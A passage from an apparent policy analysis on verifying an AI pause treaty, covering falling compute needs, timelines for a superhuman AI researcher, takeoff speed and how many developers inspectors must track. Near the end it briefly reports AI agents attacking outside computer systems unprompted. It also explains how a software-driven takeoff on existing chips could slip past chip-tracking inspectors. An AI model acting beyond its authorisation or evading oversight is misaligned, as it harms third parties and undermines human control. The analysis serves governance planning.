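Pilz and colleagues draw a more reassuring conclusion from falling compute needs. They distinguish two effects. The access effect makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect lets everyone, including the developers with the largest budgets, get more performance for the same money.

In their example, only the largest investor can train a model with some "Capability X" after one round of improvement. After a second round, a company with a moderate budget can too, and after a third, so can an individual. By then the largest investor has moved far beyond X. The largest investors therefore tend to reach each dangerous capability first, which gives them time to test for it, warn governments and build defences. For instance, they could use their better models to find software flaws before others can exploit them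 with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest users of compute addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

Leaders also keep adding compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. A rival with a fixed number of chips therefore falls further behind even if it knows all the leaders' methods.

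A project also needs compute for more than its final training run. Researchers find better methods by training many trial models, most of which fail. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60–80% of AI progress to algorithms and counts compute for experiments among the inputs. A project with 320 chips could use other people's discoveries but would make few of its own. Large-scale use also takes many chips, since an automated research workforce would need thousands of copies of a model.

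How much this helps verification depends on the danger. If a single copy of a model could help someone design a pathogen, a small cluster would be enough, and the leaders' head start would matter only if they used it to prepare a defence. Pilz and colleagues accept that in biotechnology there may be no adequate defence. They also point out that anyone who obtains a finished model, whether released or stolen, doesn't need the compute to train it. Recursive self-improvement needs experiments and many copies running at once, so for that danger the starting compute should cover the whole programme. If the programme takes ten times as much compute as the final training run, the window lasts 1.3 years longer when the compute needed falls sixfold a year, or 2.1 years longer when it falls threefold a year.

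The argument has a more serious problem under a pause. Pilz and colleagues say that a performance ceiling, beyond which more compute adds little, would let smaller actors catch up because the leaders could no longer pull away. A treaty limit creates such a ceiling by law. Companies that comply stop benefiting from the performance effect, while anyone who cheats still benefits from the access effect. The leaders can still use their pre-pause models for defence, but a hidden project needs fewer chips each year to match them.

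### Training spread over many sites

Spreading a training run over several data centres makes it harder to find by looking for very large sites, but does not reduce the number of operations the run needs. Coordinating the sites usually adds some overhead.

But it means inspectors have to count the total number of unmonitored chips, because limiting the size of any one site gives little assurance if sites can work together. Scher and colleagues make a related argument against plans that would track only newly made chips. They argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if those are a tiny share of the world's stock. By that standard, the smuggled chips in China are a serious gap, since the estimated 1.2 million H100-equivalents are nearly 40 times what a 10^26 FLOP run needs in 90 days.

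### How the MIRI draft responds, and at what cost

The MIRI draft starts with much lower limits than current laws use. Its ban on training runs above 10^24 operations would stop developers from training anything like today's leading models. Even the open models DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), both from 2025, exceeded that limit. People could keep using existing AI, and the draft exempts narrow systems such as self-driving cars, so the main loss would be the science, medicine and economic growth that better general models would have brought. The safety margin also shrinks with time. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a 10^24 run in late 2026 achieves what took 6 × 10^24 when MIRI published the draft in November 2025.

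Requiring approval and monitoring for runs of 10^22 operations or more would affect many more people. A run of that size takes about 7,000 H100-hours, which a university group or a start-up can afford. These developers would have to wait for permission and use approved methods, and inspectors would see work that the developers might prefer to keep secret. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

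The requirement to place any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility would cover equipment worth as little as about $500,000. This would burden small owners, and governments would have to use police, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find chips that companies have already sold. The limit would also need constant tightening. If compute needs kept falling threefold a year, giving the same assurance would mean lowering the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. At that point inspectors would have to watch ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong.

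They therefore want to restrict research that would make general AI more capable or undermine verification. They worry about steady progress and sudden jumps, but also that a method unlike today's could need far less compute from the start. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, few enough for governments to check through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs the agreement allows.

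Restricting research is the part of the plan with the most serious drawbacks. It limits scientific freedom and gives governments a reason to watch researchers, and Scher and colleagues themselves call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue that superintelligence controlled by one company or state would threaten freedom more. Research is also much harder to verify than chips, because ideas don't use power or pass through factories. As AI does more of the research, inspectors will learn less from tracking human researchers.

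Plan A, as backslashN describes it, takes nearly the opposite approach and would make algorithmic advances public. That would avoid policing scientists, but it would also give the best methods to anyone with hidden chips.

A long hold is hard to reconcile with any of the recent rates unless research is limited in some way. If restrictions cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the compute needed would take 11.4 years to fall from 32,000 chips to 320, instead of 4.2. For it to fall no more than a hundredfold over a ten-year hold, the gain would have to stay below about 1.6-fold a year, slightly slower than the rate Hernandez and Brown measured in image recognition before 2020.

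## Estimating when transformative AI will arrive

Besides the closing date, the test requires A, the date when the critical AI would arrive if nobody held it back. Published median forecasts for advanced AI range from 2027 to 2116, largely because forecasters are predicting different events, so the event has to be defined before its date can be estimated.

### Which milestone an agreement should use

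Planners of an agreement need to know the last point at which a limit could still prevent the harm. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of recent forecasts, distinguishes several dates that people all call "timelines". One is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. This is close to the date planners need, but it would be hard to recognise even as it happened, so they have to use an earlier technical milestone.

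The AI Futures Project defines the first four milestones below. The last column is a judgement about one harm, people losing control of AI that improves itself.

| Milestone | Definition | Could a new limit still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Yes, because people still direct the research |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Only if it takes effect almost at once |
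| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Doubtful |
| Superintelligence | AI exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional | Probably not |
| Economic transformation | AI changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution | Too late, if it follows the others |

The superhuman AI researcher is the best milestone to use for this harm, because a company that has one can improve its AI without waiting for people. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if a company trained such a system soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the finished model. Inspectors who check only training runs would be too late. The limit therefore has to be in force before the first company finishes training a superhuman researcher, and the arrival of an automated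 coder would be a warning that this deadline is near.

Agreements aimed at other harms have different deadlines. IFP cites research in which existing models designed working viral genomes, so an agreement against AI-assisted pathogens may need an earlier milestone than any in the table. An agreement meant to soften job losses could use a later one.

Economic transformation is a poor guide to when loss of control could occur, because it can lag far behind the technology. A company could have a superhuman researcher running in its data centres while hospitals and factories worked much as they do today.

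### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Model projects effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, and estimates how much an automated coder would need. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the model, based that estimate on time horizons. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version.

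In the simplest form of the method, the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace until it reaches the length an automated coder needs:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂(horizon needed ÷ horizon now)

Suppose the horizon is now 10 hours and an automated coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. Getting there takes 7.6 doublings, which would take two and a half years at four months per doubling, or three and a half years at five and a half months.

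In the full model, the horizon depends on effective compute instead of calendar time, so the forecast date moves later if chip purchases grow more slowly and earlier as AI contributes to research. The model can also make each doubling of the horizon easier than the last, on the reasoning that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. To forecast progress from an automated coder to a superhuman researcher, the model includes "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The forecasters run many simulations with different parameter values and then adjust the results by judgement.

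Time horizons have two serious weaknesses. Nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs, and the tests are running out of hard tasks. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months.

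In August 2026 the forecasters added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

time remaining = 5 months × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

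That gives May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the forecasters derived from Anthropic staff surveys, gives November 2027. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 gives May 2029. An uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range METR measured in a study of developers, although METR thinks the study understated the effect because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

The uplift method has a clearer endpoint than time horizons but depends on worse data. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a staff survey about model use was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research also showed that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. Lifland and colleagues expect staff to exaggerate their speedup but argue that the trend is still informative unless the exaggeration is growing.

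The August update also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company. In Kokotajlo's version, all three methods gave nearly the same date. I think this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kokotajlo guessed the inputs to all three, and the forecasters say they may have unconsciously favoured the answers they already believed.

### How the forecasts moved

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later clarified that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

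The December 2025 model then put full coding automation three to five years later. In the comparison that gives a five-year shift, about two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, partly because the old model contained a bug and ignored diminishing returns. Another two came from slower growth in compute and staff and from counting the compute that experiments need. The last year came from changes to other parameters. Only about 0.6 years of the total reflected AI progressing more slowly than the forecasters had expected.

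By April 2026 the forecasts were getting earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mainly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time for AI's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Opus 4.6, he also cut the horizon an automated coder needs from three years of work to one. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

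The August update changed the methods more than the dates. It also accounted for the time companies need to train a new model before they can benefit from better algorithms, which lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff. The table shows how the median date for an automated coder moved over these updates. The posts differ slightly on the December figures.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
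|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 or 2030 | early or mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The group made its largest revision in November 2026. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at 50%. Eli Lifland's forecast changed even more. Because a superhuman researcher can also do the coding, his median for an automated coder can hardly be later than the end of 2027, at least two years earlier than in August.

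The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The forecasters read METR's estimates as implying that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of estimating the new date:

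- Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027.
- Extending the speedup that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the model's simulations that match the November acceleration gives a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if they also have to match a lower estimate for May.

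These results agree partly because most of them rely on Anthropic. The company also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecasters published quickly, warned of possible errors and could not determine why their model had been wrong. The evidence strongly supports the direction of the revision but not the exact months.

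Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) provides a check that doesn't depend on Anthropic's redacted evidence. It compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if growth in compute and staff slows as they expect.

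### A simpler model and the companies' estimates

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Thomas Kwa of METR found that one of them could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. It controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents Kwa's alternative, which has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute, E, grows:

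f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E₅₀ ÷ E)^v)

E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly extra capability turns into automation. When AI does a fraction f of the tasks, people do only the rest, so their work speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f). This factor is 2 at 50% automation and 100 at 99%. Faster research then raises effective compute further, though with diminishing returns.

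With a middle value for v, raising the share of tasks automated from 50% to 99% takes roughly a 500,000-fold increase in effective compute. In the model's first year, compute grows 2.6-fold and efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At that rate, the 500,000-fold increase would take about five years. Kwa's simulations start in January 2026 with between a quarter and a half of tasks automated, and in the median case they pass 99% in 2032.

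Some of the model's assumptions are deliberately conservative. It assumes that AI never automates every task and never gains the superhuman research taste that drives the fastest simulations in the other model. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the work and puts little weight on the exact year, but thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The model dates from February, before the evidence that changed other forecasts in November.

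OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, according to IFP. They can see unreleased models and internal data, but automating research is their companies' goal, and investors welcome predictions that it will happen soon. IFP adds that Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no recent speedup in AI capabilities as of August 2026.

### What surveys and forecasting platforms add

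Surveys tend to give later dates, but the answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations, a 69-year difference for two nearly equivalent events. In December 2025, before most of the year's revisions, an aggregate of the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything, by 2030.

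The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the public. It initially reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030. It revised this wording after critics pointed out that the question had asked panellists to predict how others would judge the outcome, not how likely the outcome was. The rapid scenario also combined several abilities, with AI outperforming any software engineer, writing prize-worthy novels and independently developing cancer cures. A panellist could doubt the cures and still expect a superhuman AI researcher well before 2030.

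The panel's later questions are more useful for planning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a round in which panelists answered separate questions about general intelligence, progress on METR's time horizons and AI's effect on society by 2040.

Expert opinion on AI can quickly become outdated. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median probability of only 20.5%, and superforecasters 18%, that AI progress would accelerate threefold if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. Just over a year later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace and said that any speedup from 1.3-fold to threefold would not be surprising.

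### The case for slower effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slower change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restate it for a time of faster progress in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. For instance, AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found ways to shorten them.

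If the critical event is economic transformation, this argument could put A many years later. It gives much less reason to expect a delay if the event is the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, because a company willing to use one would not need patients, regulators or customers to do so.

Kapoor and colleagues make another argument that does apply to AI research. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If research taste belongs with the open-ended tasks, forecasts based on coding give dates that are too early.

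The evidence on research taste is mixed. Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures forecasters, cites early results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but the tasks had checkable answers, and Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to do well on such tasks. IFP describes a more relevant test, in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time, but this was a single project run by Anthropic.

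### Why the median is not enough

The 2027 median is for a superhuman researcher, whereas Kwa's 2032 median is for a different event, 99% automation, which leaves 1% of the work to people. Kwa's forecast is also nine months older. Planners can't find the median time between two milestones by subtracting one median from the other, because short timelines and fast takeoffs tend to occur in the same simulations.

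Forecasts also differ in what they assume about policy. The dates the AI Futures Project has published since August assume that development moves as fast as is technically feasible. That assumption suits this test, because using a forecast that already allows for governments slowing AI down would count the agreement's effect twice.

The tails of a forecast matter because the critical AI could arrive before inspectors are ready or after the window for verification has closed. In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for an automated coder were only 26 months apart, but Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by October 2070. Halstead gave a 20% chance that it would come after the start of 2035, the middle estimate for when China can make competitive AI chips without foreign machines.

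Past revisions are another reason to keep the distributions wide. The same group moved its dates several years later in 2025, then about as much earlier in 2026. An agreement would take longer to negotiate than the time between these revisions, so it should not depend on the latest median.

### Three distributions

These distributions are for the date a superhuman AI researcher arrives, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They combine published forecasts with judgement, since no source gives all nine dates.

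| Distribution | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | March 2027 | October 2027 | April 2030 |
| Middle | mid-2027 | mid-2028 | start of 2036 |
| Long | 2029 | 2032 | 2050 |

The short distribution follows the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues. Its late end uses Kokotajlo's August date for an automated coder. That date is probably early for the harder milestone, but it allows for some chance that the November evidence is misleading.

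The middle distribution takes its median from Mowshowitz and the AI companies' estimate of 2028. Its late end is the year by which Kwa expects superhuman researchers if progress does not stall.

The long distribution is centred on METR's simple model, with 99% automation as a rough substitute for a superhuman researcher. Its late end comes from Halstead's August forecast, which gave a 90% chance that an automated coder would arrive by January 2050. This distribution fits the evidence of late 2026 least well, but it becomes much more plausible if Kapoor and colleagues are right that success on checkable tasks does not carry over to open-ended research.

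## How takeoff speed changes the number of actors to be checked

A forecast of when the critical AI will arrive concerns only the leading developer, but an agreement also has to cover everyone close enough behind to develop such an AI. The number of these actors depends on takeoff speed and on lag, the time by which a developer or country trails the leader.

### The lag rule

Suppose the leading developer automates AI research and then needs T months to get far beyond human ability. An agreement has to cover every developer that would automate AI research less than T months after the leader, because the leader's takeoff would still be under way. A developer further behind would begin its takeoff only after the leader's had ended.

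The table applies this rule to five imaginary developers with lags of 0, 3, 8, 14 and 24 months.

| Length of takeoff | Developers to check | Their lags in months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 0, 3 |
| 9 months | 3 | 0, 3, 8 |
| 18 months | 4 | 0, 3, 8, 14 |
| 3 years | 5 | 0, 3, 8, 14, 24 |

The AI Futures Project's median takeoff forecasts run from 9 to 18 months, which would mean checking three or four of the five. The uncertainty is much wider. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from before the group's November revisions, Lifland gave a median of two years from an automated coder to superintelligence and an 80th percentile of about ten years. In a ten-year takeoff, the actors to be checked would include companies that nobody has founded yet.

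For a treaty, the number of governments matters more than the number of developers. In this example, if the two leading developers are American, a six-month takeoff would end before any foreign developer joined it, and the United States could in principle deal with both American developers through domestic law. A takeoff longer than eight months would bring in a second government.

During a pause, followers keep approaching the point where the leaders stopped, so every developer that can catch up before the pause ends will eventually need checking, however fast the takeoff would have been. For a ten-year pause, that would probably mean all five. A fast takeoff therefore reduces the number of parties needed to start an agreement, but not the number needed to sustain a long one. It also makes cheating by any of them more dangerous, since a developer that broke the pause could have AI far beyond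 human ability within months.

### How far behind the followers are

According to IFP, Chinese models and open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have historically trailed the frontier by around eight months. IFP therefore expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, by the end of 2026.

One forecaster guesses that if the United States halted, China would need 10–14 months to reach the point where the United States had stopped, even though the same forecaster puts China's current models only about six months behind. Catching up would take longer than the current gap because China is building up compute more slowly and because its developers would no longer have new American models to learn from.

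Followers learn from the leader partly through distillation, which shortens their lag only while they can use the stronger model's output. If the leader kept its best systems for internal research during a takeoff, as many forecasters expect, followers would have nothing new to distil and their lag would probably grow.

Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can remove most of a developer's lag at once. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China starts well behind but trails by only a few months after stealing the leading company's weights. In the table's example, a theft that cut one developer's lag from 14 months to three would raise the number of actors to check in a six-month takeoff from two to three. A stolen model normally loses value as the leader develops better ones, but during a pause it would stay at the frontier. The thief would still need enough chips to run it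 at scale.

Open-weight models have a similar effect on the slowest followers. If someone released the weights of a dangerous model eight months after the leader built one, the developers 14 and 24 months behind could start using it immediately. A nine-month takeoff would then involve all five developers.

Lags also become harder to interpret when the leader accelerates. Suppose a follower is eight months behind a leader that has moved at twice the normal pace throughout those eight months. At the normal pace, the follower needs 16 months to cover the same ground. Lifland said in the interview that a two-month lead is very wide in a fast takeoff. The leader might widen it further by buying chips from rivals, since better AI would make each chip worth more to the leader than to them. But he expected the race between companies to be closer than *AI 2027* assumed, because compute had turned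 out to be less concentrated among them.

### Theories of takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known definition of a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous impact, somebody will build a slightly worse one with a somewhat smaller impact, and competition will push people to use it.

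A slow takeoff in this sense means that AI has large effects earlier, while the most dangerous systems are still some way off. It does not mean that powerful AI comes late. Those early effects would give governments visible warnings and many companies a reason to build their own systems.

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) measures takeoff by automation instead of economic output. It runs from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. How long this takes depends on how much more effective compute the second kind of AI needs and how fast effective compute grows:

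takeoff time = ln(gap in effective compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

If the gap is 10,000-fold and growth is 13-fold a year, the first-year rate in METR's simple model, takeoff lasts about 3.6 years. If AI doubled the pace of progress, so that each year brought two years' growth, takeoff would last 1.8 years. Davidson's median was about three years, much longer than the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Part of the difference is that Davidson measures from an AI that could do a fifth of cognitive tasks, which should arrive well before the automated coder that the AI Futures Project starts from.

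The fastest forecasts assume that AI can improve itself on the chips its developer already has. Daniel Eth and Davidson analysed this possibility in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, which then find further improvements. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

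Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total past research effort doubles. If the amount of research being done grows in step with efficiency, the time each doubling takes, as a fraction of the time for the one before, is:

2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the next takes 4.2 months and the one after that three. If this pattern continued, there would be infinitely many doublings within about 20 months, although physical limits would stop them sooner. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and the acceleration dies away. An r above 1 is therefore enough for a software explosion if research needs only AI researchers.

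They also need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, a tenfold increase in labour with no extra compute speeds up progress only about 3.5-fold. If the formula is right and compute stays fixed, an r of 2 is barely enough for an explosion and growth is close to steady, because each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, compared with 71% before.

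Even this formula may be too generous, because it allows labour to replace compute indefinitely. Research may instead need the two in roughly fixed proportions, so that extra AI researchers soon have nothing to do but wait for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this on data from four AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Labour could easily replace compute in one version of their model, but hardly at all in the version that allowed for the growing size of experiments on leading models. The data also come from a period when people did nearly all the research.

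An agreement that caps research compute would work much better in the second case, because a developer with millions of automated researchers but few chips would still make slow progress.

### Why a software-driven takeoff weakens chip tracking

Inspectors who track chips look for new purchases, new data centres and large training runs, but a software-driven takeoff may need none of these. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and buys no more for a year. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold in that year, the company can do what would have taken 600,000 chips at the start. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the gain would be 36-fold, and the same chips would do the work of 3.6 million. This could happen while the inspectors' chip count stayed correct and TSMC and ASML remained as dominant as they are today.

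The computations are also harder to recognise. An automated researcher is a trained model answering requests, which most proposed limits allow. Many of its experiments would be training runs much smaller than those treaties are meant to stop. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s could complete about 31,000 experiments of 10^22 operations each, the size at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval. Capping the data connections between groups of chips would prevent a large training run but interfere much less with this work.

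Inspectors would therefore need to know how much of a company's compute goes to research, which is hard when the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon. Tadepalli argues that the importance of research compute is a reason to restrict it directly. Under such rules, counting chips would still give inspectors an upper limit on the research a company can do, but the agreement would depend on checking how the company uses its chips.

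A takeoff that relies on new chips would give inspectors more to see and more time to respond. The developer would have to order the chips, build or rent somewhere to put them, and find electricity, and a country could block any of these steps.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The strongest evidence of acceleration is METR's finding, in its assessment of Anthropic, that capabilities were improving at about twice their historical rate. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

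The twofold estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

Cotra calculates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods, so the methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, the labour speedup must be roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. It must be higher still by now, perhaps tenfold, because faster progress has used up the easier discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

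The calculation can also support the other side of the argument, because if a tenfold speedup in labour only doubles progress, compute and the growing difficulty of research are already holding AI back a great deal. Tadepalli also argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have given them more compute to match. Allowing for that extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to under half. The dispute is partly about what counts as a cause, since AI would have been the reason for allocating the compute. But an agreement that limited research compute could still have prevented much of the speedup.

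Tests by outsiders are less clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By August, according to IFP, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speedup. Both findings can be true if reasoning models raised the pace of progress once and it then stayed level. In that case, the April result is not evidence that AI was accelerating its own development. IFP also thinks that even fully automating AI research might only keep capabilities growing at their current rate.

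Access to unreleased models explains some of the remaining disagreement. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see an unchanged trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos. The acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's internal models are included. In the spring, Todd had warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was one data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's later evidence largely resolves the concern about relying on a single model.

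Anthropic's own statements are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. He was arguing for a slowdown that would restrict his own company, but he was also describing its products. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

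AI has probably accelerated progress at Anthropic, but the evidence that it has done so across the industry is much weaker. How widely the speedup is shared affects how many developers an agreement must cover. If two companies start level and one then moves twice as fast, the slower one is six months behind after a year. Lags like that would leave fewer developers close to the frontier even before a takeoff began. If the others are accelerating too, or can copy what the leader did, the lags stay short and more developers will need checking.

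### Few parties or more time

With a fast takeoff, negotiators may need only two governments, but they have only months to notice the danger, reach a deal and send inspectors. They might not notice it in time, because companies keep much of the evidence secret and the best models may be unreleased. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a company and its outside reviewers can disagree about whether a warning has occurred, a foreign government has little chance of judging this from public information.

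A slow takeoff gives everyone longer to respond, but it also increases the number of mid-size actors to be checked. These are companies or states that trail the frontier but could reach a dangerous capability with their own compute. More of them have time to catch up, and the compute they need keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 32,000 H100s for 90 days at the start of a takeoff takes about 14,000 after nine months and about 130 after five years. Very few organisations could assemble 14,000 H100s without attracting attention, but a great many could assemble 130.

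The chance that somebody cheats also grows with the number of parties and the length of the agreement. If each party has a 2% chance each year of cheating without being caught, the chance that at least one of two parties does so within a year is about 4%. With five parties over five years, it is about 40%. These figures assume that parties cheat independently, but in practice a government that suspected a rival of breaking the deal would be more tempted to break it too.

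In return, governments get warning, and the events of 2026 suggest that warnings can change minds. In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to slow AI development. Amodei made his proposal after a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside computer systems without being told to. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

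Political will can also produce bad policy, and IFP worries that a backlash against AI could lead to blunt measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Delay is a problem too, because compute verification gets harder to set up as untracked chips accumulate. In the AXRP interview, Lifland called slow takeoffs less pressing because people can do something about them later. That reasoning is sensible for most kinds of preparation, but less so for verification.

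### When a slow takeoff helps and when it closes the window

A slow takeoff is more useful to governments if the slow part comes early, between an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher, because they then have time to prepare before the critical AI exists. If the slow part comes later, between a superhuman researcher and superintelligence, dangerous models would already be running and more followers would be building their own.

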